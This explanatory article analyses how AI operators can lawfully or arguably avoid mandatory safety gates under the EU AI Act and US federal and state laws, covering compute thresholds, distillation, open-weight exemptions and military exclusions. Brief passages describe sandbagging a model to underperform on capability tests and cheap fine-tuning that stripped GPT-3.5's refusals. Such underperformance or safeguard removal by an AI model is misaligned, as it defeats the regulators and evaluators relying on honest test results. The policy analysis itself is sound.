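# Loopholes and bypasses in mandatory safety gates for AI deployments

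## What a safety gate is and what counts as going round it

A safety gate is a step that an operator must complete before or while deploying an AI system, such as a test, a government review, an audit or a human sign-off. "Operator" here means whoever develops, sells or uses the system and would have to pass the gate. Medicines, aircraft and machinery have had gates for decades, and legislatures have begun to write them for AI. The largest set is in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The United States has a voluntary testing scheme, but its comparable federal rules for powerful general models are still bills.

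Operators do not always go through the safety gate a legislature intended for them. Sometimes the rule never covered their system, or the legislature deliberately exempted it. Sometimes an operator changes the product, restructures the company or moves the launch date so that the rule no longer applies. Much of this is lawful, or at least arguably so, and should therefore be treated separately from ordinary law-breaking.

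### The five parts of a gate

Five parts determine how a gate works. The trigger is the condition that decides whether the gate applies to a given system, use or company. The required step is the work that someone must finish. The clock is the time allowed for that work, and it matters most when a government reviewer does the work. The default at expiry determines whether the operator may deploy or must keep waiting if time runs out without a decision. The consequence is what follows if someone skips the step, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the product.

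A gate can be strict in one part and weak in another. A heavy fine has no effect if a system never meets the conditions that trigger the gate, and a thorough test doesn't prevent deployment if the operator may deploy as soon as the reviewer misses a deadline.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some practices outright, and no test can make them lawful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans, one on AI-made intimate images of real people who have not consented and one on AI-made child sexual abuse material.

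Most of the Act's gates apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes education and biometrics (recognising people by their faces or other bodily features). It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo outside assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

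Chatbots and generators of synthetic images, sound, video or text fall into a more lightly regulated group. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes their operators as having transparency duties, such as marking synthetic output as artificial. These systems do not have to pass a test, and all remaining systems have hardly any duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many different products. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) is above a certain amount.

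The Act also divides operators by role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional setting. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the provider's role is the most burdensome. A deployer that changes a system enough can take on the provider's duties.

The high-risk gates do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late, so the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

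### Three gates taken apart

For a company that sells exam-grading software, the trigger is the software's use, because grading falls under education on the Annex III list. Before the software goes on sale, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The company does the checking itself, because only biometric systems on that list can need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's amending law. So there is no review period that could expire, and software without an assessment must stay off the market. If the company sells it anyway, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reference edition of the law, gives this ceiling for most operator duties.

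The most recent proposal for a government review before release is the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would apply when a developer first releases a "covered" foundation model or deploys one after a substantial modification. The developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could also deploy it if the government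 failed to finish the review in time.

MeriTalk mentions no penalty for skipping that review. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, does specify penalties. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying, or face fines starting at $1 million a day.

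President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also includes a 30-day period, but the scheme is voluntary, so it is not a mandatory gate. MeriTalk reports that the order requires agencies to develop a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

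A human sign-off is a smaller-scale gate that is repeated for as long as the system is in use. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires one for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article sets no deadline for them to do so. A breach falls under the same €15 million or 3% ceiling. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

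The two AI Act gates stay shut until somebody completes the required step. The Gottheimer bill's gate would open automatically if the reviewer missed the deadline, so its strength would depend on how many reviewers the agency has and how fast they work.

### Gaps, exemptions, bypasses and plain breaches

The exam-grading company can also serve to separate several things that people tend to call loopholes.

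A scope gap exists when a system or use poses the risk a gate is meant for but does not meet the gate's trigger, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, the Act's definition of an AI system leaves out software that runs solely on rules written by people. A school's grading program that runs only on rules teachers wrote by hand therefore doesn't meet the trigger, though it may misgrade a pupil as badly as a trained model would.

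An exemption is a deliberate release from the gate, written into the rule. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a university that builds a grader only to study grading does not have to carry out an assessment.

A bypass is a deployment that reaches the same result as a gated one without completing the safety step. Yew and colleagues give a hypothetical example from education, in which a company presents its product as a general-purpose model that has many uses, including in schools. The company then claims that the lighter rules for models apply, rather than the rules for high-risk systems. The product still reaches the same classrooms. It is unclear whether a court would accept the label, particularly if the company's sales staff mainly target schools.

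A bypass is an action an operator takes, unlike a gap, which is part of the rule. Operators often bypass a gate by steering a product into an existing gap or exemption. The number of gaps in a statute therefore doesn't show how many operators use them.

In plain non-compliance, the company sells its grader as a grader, skips the assessment and hopes that nobody asks. The gate applies, so the company has broken the law. More inspectors and larger fines are a sensible response to that, but they do much less about a bypass that the wording of the rule allows.

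"Bypass" can also mean cleverly wording a request so that a chatbot produces something its filter should have blocked. A user who does this defeats a safeguard inside the product and has no legal gate to pass. This is a separate subject with its own research on attacks and defences, but EU law uses the word "circumvention" for both. Recital 22 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, uses it for circumvention of the Regulation by operators based abroad. The European Union's 2026 amendments use it for users who get past technical safeguards against intimate images, and they require the provider to allow for such misuse as far as it is reasonably foreseeable.

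### Avoision and its three tiers

"Avoision" means conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues take the word from the legal scholar Leo Katz's *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996) and apply it to the AI Act. They include a strategy in their catalogue only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent in some way, and leaves the firm better off than compliance would.

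Neither of the first two conditions is easy to apply. It is hard to say whether conduct defeats the intent of the Act, because the Act has two declared aims, to promote the uptake of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A firm that publishes its model to benefit from the open-source exemption may be serving the first aim. Yew and colleagues accept this, and use the word "avoision" only for firms that benefit from the exemption while giving competitors and researchers little they can use.

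Their catalogue includes "sandbagging", in which a developer tunes a model to do badly on the tests that would put it in a stricter category, but this may break the letter of the law. They compare it with Volkswagen's defeat devices, which cut a car's emissions during testing and were illegal. A regulator might well treat sandbagging as deception too, in which case it belongs under non-compliance.

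The catalogue has three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to the firm afterwards.

At the first tier, the firm puts itself outside the law's scope, so it has no obligations under it. Yew and colleagues give a parallel from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified". An AI firm might run its models outside the EU and give their output to an employee who is also outside the EU and makes the decision that affects European customers. The Act's drafters foresaw part of this, since it covers foreign operators if their systems' output is used in the EU, but the firm would reply that only a human decision had crossed the border.

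At the second tier, the firm stays within the scope of the Act but claims an exemption from some or all of its duties. Japan's whaling fleet killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules. An AI company could similarly label commercial development as research, keep the findings to itself and later use the resulting data or models in its products. Such claims can fail, as they did for several defendants in American patent cases who claimed an experimental-use exemption for work meant to raise revenue.

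At the third tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies but moves into a category with lighter requirements. Yew and colleagues give an example from the legal scholar Dan Burk. By their account, Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 with its wheels spaced so that it counted as a light truck, because American environmental rules were less burdensome for light trucks than for passenger cars. Light trucks attracted an import tax, however, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts, which turned them back into light trucks. The tax and the environmental rules applied at different times, so the company could put the vehicle in the more favourable category for each.

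Under the AI Act, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. To avoid them, it may steer the system with written instructions instead of retraining it, and argue that this is not a substantial modification, even where the effect is the same.

All this describes what firms could do. Yew and colleagues call their strategies hypotheses, found little documentation of avoision under the Act, and warn that courts may yet rule some of the strategies out. The later change of dates makes direct evidence even scarcer, because the Act will have no high-risk gate in force until December 2027, although firms can reorganise in advance.

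### When going round the gate pays

The last of the three conditions is that the manoeuvre must leave the firm better off financially. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They compare this with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Those top rates are for banned practices, and the exam-grading company would face a ceiling of €15 million or 3%. At either level, avoision appeals to a firm that wants to escape the cost of compliance but keep to the wording of the rules to avoid a fine.

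A simple inequality can set out an operator's choice. It is an illustration, and no finding about how real companies behave. Going round the gate is the cheaper course if

R + pF < C + dT

The left side is the cost of going round the gate, where R is the cost of rearranging the product or the business, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. The right side is the cost of passing the gate, where C is the cost of the step itself, d is the cost of each day's delay and T is the number of days the operator has to wait.

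Suppose R is 5, C is 2 and d is 1 (invented figures, in millions of euros), and the bypass is lawful, so there is no penalty. Going round costs 5, and passing the gate costs 2 plus 1 for each day of waiting. With a two-day wait, passing costs 4, so the operator does better to pass. At three days the costs are equal, and with any longer wait going round is cheaper. With a 30-day wait, passing costs 32, while going round still costs 5.

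A penalty changes the calculation only if it has a real chance of being imposed. If F is 100, again an invented figure, and the wait is 30 days, going round the gate is still worthwhile as long as p is below 27%. For an operator that keeps to the letter of the law, p is close to zero, so even a tenfold increase in the fine would hardly matter. A legislature that wants to reach such an operator has to change the other terms. It can write a trigger that is expensive to rearrange around, which raises R, or it can make the step cheaper or quicker.

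Going round the gate becomes more attractive when a company makes several releases. The company may incur R only once, by moving its servers or redrafting its product description, and rely on the new arrangement for every later release, but C and dT recur with each release through the gate. With the same invented numbers and no waiting, three releases through the gate cost 6, which is more than 5.

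The inequality omits reputation, conscience and liability. Customers, employees and investors may turn against a company that they catch dodging a safety test, and some customers will pay more for a product that has passed one. Conscience matters too, as some engineers want the test because they want to know what it will find. Liability could outweigh everything else. If an untested system injures people, the damages may far exceed any regulatory fine, and the operator will have no assessment to show that it took care. The formula also treats p as known to the operator. Where courts have not yet interpreted the law, the operator is guessing, and a wrong guess may lead it to pay for an assessment it did not need or to release a product under a reading of the law that a judge later rejects.

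## Size, compute and capability thresholds

A legislature can spare operators some of this guesswork by setting a numerical threshold. For large general-purpose models, the threshold is usually an amount of training compute, because compute rises roughly with capability and the developer knows it in advance. American legislatures have settled on 10^26 operations. No developer would reach that figure by accident, since ten thousand leading chips from 2023, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, would need about nine and a half months.

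California's law on advanced models, SB 53, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it (statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer can make this judgement early and easily when the threshold is based on compute, but outsiders have more trouble verifying it because leading companies mostly don't disclose their compute figures.

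Revenue and spending are easier to check, since they appear in company accounts. But they measure whether a company can afford safety work, and a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large one's. A capability trigger, such as being able to help a novice make a nerve agent, measures the danger directly, but somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the testing requirement applies to it.

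### The laws and bills compared

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys such a model. For most developers, the report contains little more than a contact channel, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. This is a light gate because no official has to approve the report.

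A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, engaging in serious criminal conduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A large developer must also write, publish and follow its own safety framework.

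New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions. Both add a registration gate, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Other breaches can cost $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same penalties and, from 2028, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

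New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a compute trigger of 10^26 and two higher tiers based on what a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over 36 months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S.2938, has no size test for companies. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) bases its account of the draft's thresholds on a policy framework that Anthropic published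 in June 2026. DLA Piper (2025) gives the European compute threshold as 10^25, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute trigger | Company-size test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Law; model rules have applied since August 2025 | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | DLA Piper |
| California SB 53 | Law since 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates, for the heavier duties | AGORA |
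| New York RAISE Act | Law, amended March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since 6 July 2026; registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026; under revision | Above 10^26 FLOP | Tiers by AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
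| S.2938 | Senate bill, introduced 29 September 2025; in committee | A compute threshold | None | U.S. Senate |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft; not introduced | "Very large models" | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Baker Botts |

The federal entries may change soon. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws. The full revised text was still unavailable at the end of that month. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Democratic majority in both chambers whose plans for AI are still unclear.

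### Strong models below the line

A common approximation of a language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Meta reported nearly twelve times as much compute, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, but V3 matched or beat that model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion, but modest errors in the scores would matter little given such a large difference in compute.

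Better algorithms let developers build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold, while bigger budgets lead to more models that cross it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An unchanged threshold could eventually cover many models that are well behind the best and still miss an efficient model that is close to the best.

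In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. It has no express rule for adding the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total.

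To address this problem, an early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered distilled models only if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March amendment replaced the definitions with California's, which gave developers a single set of definitions across states but removed the only provision in these state laws aimed specifically at distilled models. The text now in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has no distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the same amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%.

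SB 53's compute threshold does not count computation at run time, although a model can often solve harder problems if it works through many steps, or makes many attempts, before it answers. The threshold does count the compute a developer uses to train a model to reason this way, because it includes reinforcement learning. Two companies could deploy the same model, one with a few seconds of computation per question and the other with several hours, and the threshold would apply to both in the same way.

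The revenue tests leave a different gap. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the chip in the opening example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, which a start-up with rich investors can afford before it has sold anything. Under the three state laws, that start-up would be a frontier developer and would have to publish the short report, but not a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. Because the tests use the previous calendar year's revenue, a company whose sales take off in March would not count as large until the following January.

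California's legislature knowingly accepted part of this gap. It acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. It waited to avoid burdening smaller companies. Waiting is defensible while dangerous capabilities appear only in the most expensive models, but it becomes harder to defend as the cost of those capabilities falls.

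### A modifier that uses 30% of the original compute

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. A second company trains it further with another 2.7 × 10^25 operations, equal to 30% of the original compute, and sells the result.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. In this example, the modifier stays just below that threshold of 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The original developer provides a model presumed to pose systemic risk, so it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, document it and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties passes to the modifier. If the modifier sells the model as exam-grading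 software, it will have the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027, but those duties apply to the grading product.

If the second company had used 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train its own model, it would have been well above the 10^25 line and would have had all the systemic-risk duties. By starting from somebody else's model, it probably has a stronger product and fewer duties. If it had used 34%, it would have become the provider of the modified model.

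California's SB 53 gives a different answer for the same two companies. The original model is below the 10^26 threshold, so its developer has no duties under the law. But SB 53 counts the compute for the original run together with later modifications, which brings the total to 1.17 × 10^26 and makes the modified model a frontier model. The modifier appears to be the frontier developer that must publish a transparency report, and with revenue above $500 million it would also need a safety framework. However, the statute also describes a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute, and the modifier could argue that it used only 2.7 × 10^25 itself. If a court agreed, no company would be responsible for the frontier model under SB 53.

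The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) would avoid that argument by defining a covered developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. Because the bill uses no fraction, it would cover more modifiers, but they would be less sure whether it applies to them.

The one-third guideline is only indicative and does not bind the courts, and the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the guideline instead sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. In the example, the modifier's 2.7 × 10^25 would be about eight times that limit. Modifiers therefore have an incentive to produce a high estimate of the original compute.

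A bigger weakness is that some of the most dangerous changes need hardly any compute. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and removed much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A threshold of one third, or even one thousandth, would miss that. But treating everyone who does a little fine-tuning as a model provider would burden thousands of firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. The Commission's figure protects those firms and leaves other rules to address the risk from small modifications.

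### The open-weight exemption

In August 2026 the White House decided to exclude open-weight models from the voluntary 30-day review scheme under the executive order of 2 June, even though anyone can modify these models because their developers have published the trained parameters.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the scheme would examine the cybersecurity risks of top products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but would not apply to open models. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds that officials told companies this at a closed meeting on 4 August. The White House had not published the framework at that point, so this account of the exact trigger relies on what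 these people told reporters.

One practical argument for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to give the American government an unreleased model and cannot be compelled to by a voluntary scheme. Asking only American developers of open models to submit theirs would put them at a disadvantage. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in the industry argue that open models also improve security, since outside researchers can examine them.

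The case against is that a developer cannot recall published weights. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can change the model or cut off access, but copies of an open one stay on other people's computers. Users can also strip out its safeguards, as the GPT-3.5 experiment suggests. A review before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would gain from such a rule, though this does not make the argument wrong.

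Distillation can pass some of a closed model's ability to an open one. In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using distillation to improperly extract data from American models. He had not proved the accusation publicly, but the method is real. Under the exemption, the government could review a closed model and ask for safeguards, and part of that model's ability could then reappear in an open model that nobody had reviewed.

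Reviewing the leading closed models can warn the government about a new capability before anyone can download an open model that has it. The warning is of little use unless open models lag far enough behind to give defenders time to repair vulnerable software. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate predates Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and reports from August differ on the current gap. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that open models do not yet match the top American ones. Bloomberg describes a wave of Chinese open models that rival top American ones, but adds that such models have typically lagged behind the most advanced. Neither report measures the gap in cyber capability, the capability the scheme is meant to address.

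Open models' average lag on general benchmarks is a weak reason to exempt them regardless of capability. A scheme could instead exempt open models only while they score below a set level on cyber tests. This would keep most of the exemption's practical benefits and would cover the first open model to reach that level, at least if its developer was willing to cooperate.

The mandatory rules do not follow the White House's approach. SB 53 counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, which includes publishing weights. S.2938 explicitly covers open-source release. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

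### Whether thresholds change conduct

So far, merger control offers better evidence on thresholds than AI does. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires American companies to notify the competition authorities of large mergers and wait before completing them. In 2001 an amendment raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Smaller deals that harmed competition stayed illegal, but companies no longer had to report them. Annual notifications fell from 4,926 in 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, partly because merger activity also slumped.

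The economist Thomas Wollmann used the amendment as a natural experiment in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019). He compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the amendment. He also compared mergers within one industry, where the parties are likely to be competitors, with mergers across industries. For the newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. A general boom in small deals would have raised mergers across industries too, but those did not rise in the same way. The most likely explanation is that companies had been holding back deals they expected the authorities to question.

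Wollmann's merger study is good evidence that companies respond to the loss of advance scrutiny even when the underlying prohibition stays in place, but it is weaker evidence about AI thresholds. Wollmann studied a threshold that was raised, which exempted deals of a size that previously needed advance review, and did not show companies shrinking deals to fit below a fixed threshold. Industry codes identify competitors only roughly, and more mergers between competitors do not by themselves prove higher prices. A merger threshold also applies to thousands of deals a year by many companies, whereas only a few developers train the largest AI models.

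There is no public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately kept a model below a compute or revenue threshold. A low compute figure wouldn't prove it, because developers have strong commercial reasons to save compute anyway. For example, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and attributed this to OpenAI shifting effort to the later stages of training, which had become a better use of its chips.

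The incentive to stay below a threshold differs between companies. For a leading developer, staying below 10^26 may mean selling a weaker model than its rivals, while the duties it would escape in California consist mostly of publishing documents that leading companies already publish. The cost of rearrangement, R in the earlier inequality, is then far higher than the cost of the gate. By contrast, a modifier that plans to use 34% of a model's original compute can drop to 30% with little loss and avoid the duties of a model provider in the EU. If deliberate avoidance occurs, it is more likely among modifiers and second-rank developers, whose compute figures attract little attention.

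Economists often detect threshold avoidance by looking for an unusual cluster of cases just below the threshold. So few models exceed 10^26 that such a cluster could not yet be distinguished from chance. If the projections for 2030 are right, the test will become possible, provided someone collects reliable compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold.

### Repairing the trigger

Capability triggers deal most directly with efficient and distilled models. A law that applied to any model reaching a set score on a test of cyberattack skills would cover the model however the developer had achieved the score. But the developer could tune the model to do badly on the test, and a small company would have to pay for testing before it knew whether the law covered it. The EU combines the methods. It presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of compute poses systemic risk,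 though the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. This can cover models that a fixed threshold would miss, but only if the Commission notices them.

Letting regulators update thresholds would help keep them from becoming outdated. Cairncross has argued that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after completion. That is an exaggeration, but the 10^26 threshold already dates from a Biden-era executive order that President Trump rescinded. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new act of Parliament and Council. California's arrangement is weaker because only the Legislature can adopt changes. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invites comments on the definitions, and the department's first recommendations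 are due by 1 January 2027. Leaving the decision to the Legislature protects developers from sudden changes, including during a training run, but the threshold may stay the same for years after the department advises changing it. A regulator with more freedom would act faster, though companies could lobby it to raise the threshold as easily as the public could ask it to lower it.

An either-or test helps cover companies that have money but few sales. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it had no revenue. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) goes further by basing its higher tiers on spending alone. It counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts, which removes one obvious way to make the figure look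 smaller. But because security and evaluation count, a company close to the next tier could stay out of it by spending less on safety. Both proposals keep the compute condition, so a rich company with a powerful but efficiently trained model still would not be covered.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King defends the bill's design because it leaves technical standards out of the statute and has licensed private bodies assess each very large developer's framework. That lets the content of the checks change with the technology. However, the trigger that determines which developers are covered is fixed, so this flexibility doesn't extend to models below the threshold.

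All three state laws count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it. This stops a group from avoiding the revenue threshold by placing its models in a subsidiary with no revenue. A large investor's revenue doesn't count if the investor lacks control. The laws have no equivalent rule for affiliates' compute, so two sister companies could split a training run. Like the modifier in the earlier example, each could then argue that it had not itself used 10^26 operations.

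Other drafts have provisions that address this. The early RAISE text directed courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had built to avoid liability and that would frustrate penalties. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users, counted across affiliates and "substantially similar offerings", so that a company could not stay below the threshold by selling one product under several names. A law could do the same for compute by adding together all the training that affiliates had contributed to one model. This would create little extra work for most developers, because a group that trains a model across several subsidiaries already has to track the total.

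## Excluded uses and product types

Compute and revenue thresholds rest on numbers that somebody could check. Many other gates depend on what a system is for or what type of product it counts as, and the operator usually writes the description that determines whether the gate applies.

### Capability, purpose and product type

A capability trigger applies a gate to every system that can do a certain thing. A purpose trigger applies it only where the operator intends a certain use, and a product-type trigger only where the system belongs to a named class, such as search engines or autonomous vehicles. Lawyers at the American firm ZwillGen contrast the EU AI Act, which applies according to intended purpose, with SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. SB 243 covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's emotional needs, even if nobody designed them to.

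Purpose triggers can distinguish between uses of the same language model, whereas a capability trigger would send writing a menu, grading an exam and ranking job applicants all through the heaviest gate. But a description is much easier to change than a capability. To make a model less capable, a company has to retrain or restrict it and will probably lose customers. Rewording the manual costs almost nothing, so R, the cost of rearrangement in the earlier inequality, is close to zero.

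The AI Act makes relabelling harder by defining intended purpose to include the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documents. A provider that excludes recruitment in the manual but advertises to recruiters has contradicted itself in writing. The definition is less effective against a provider that doesn't mention the use and lets customers discover it themselves. A provider whose system is clearly on the high-risk list can sometimes still declare that its own version poses little risk.

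### Military, security and research uses in the EU

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole Act. The exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies to any type of entity, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains why the drafters excluded military and national security uses. They considered public international law the better framework for lethal force and other military activity. National security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and has its own operational needs and national rules.

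The Act defines neither military purposes nor national security. ECNL (2022), a civil-society group, complained about this when the law was a draft, noting that the treaty provisions it relied on didn't define them either. National security is the harder term because it overlaps with public security, which the Act does cover. A post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice and that a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion. In *Cop out*, the campaign group Statewatch gives the example of police software that could look for "irregular travelling patterns" in air and other traffic. The Act would apply if the police ran it to catch smugglers, but an intelligence service could run the same software on the same travellers to find terrorists, and would probably claim the exclusion.

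Suppose an army buys software that searches drone footage for the faces of known fighters. The Act does not require anyone to assess it. The police later borrow it for a week to look for suspects in recorded footage of a demonstration. Under Recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system into scope, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the police could not lawfully use it without the required assessment.

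The rule is sound, but it makes the wrong party responsible for compliance. The police didn't build the software, and the contractor has the information about its training data, some of which the army may have classified. If the contractor had sold the product to both the army and the police from the start, the product would have had a mixed purpose, and the contractor would have had to ensure compliance. Selling to the army first and leaving the police to borrow the product spares the contractor an assessment. Enforcement would also depend on somebody noticing the loan, and the people most likely to notice it work for the two agencies involved.

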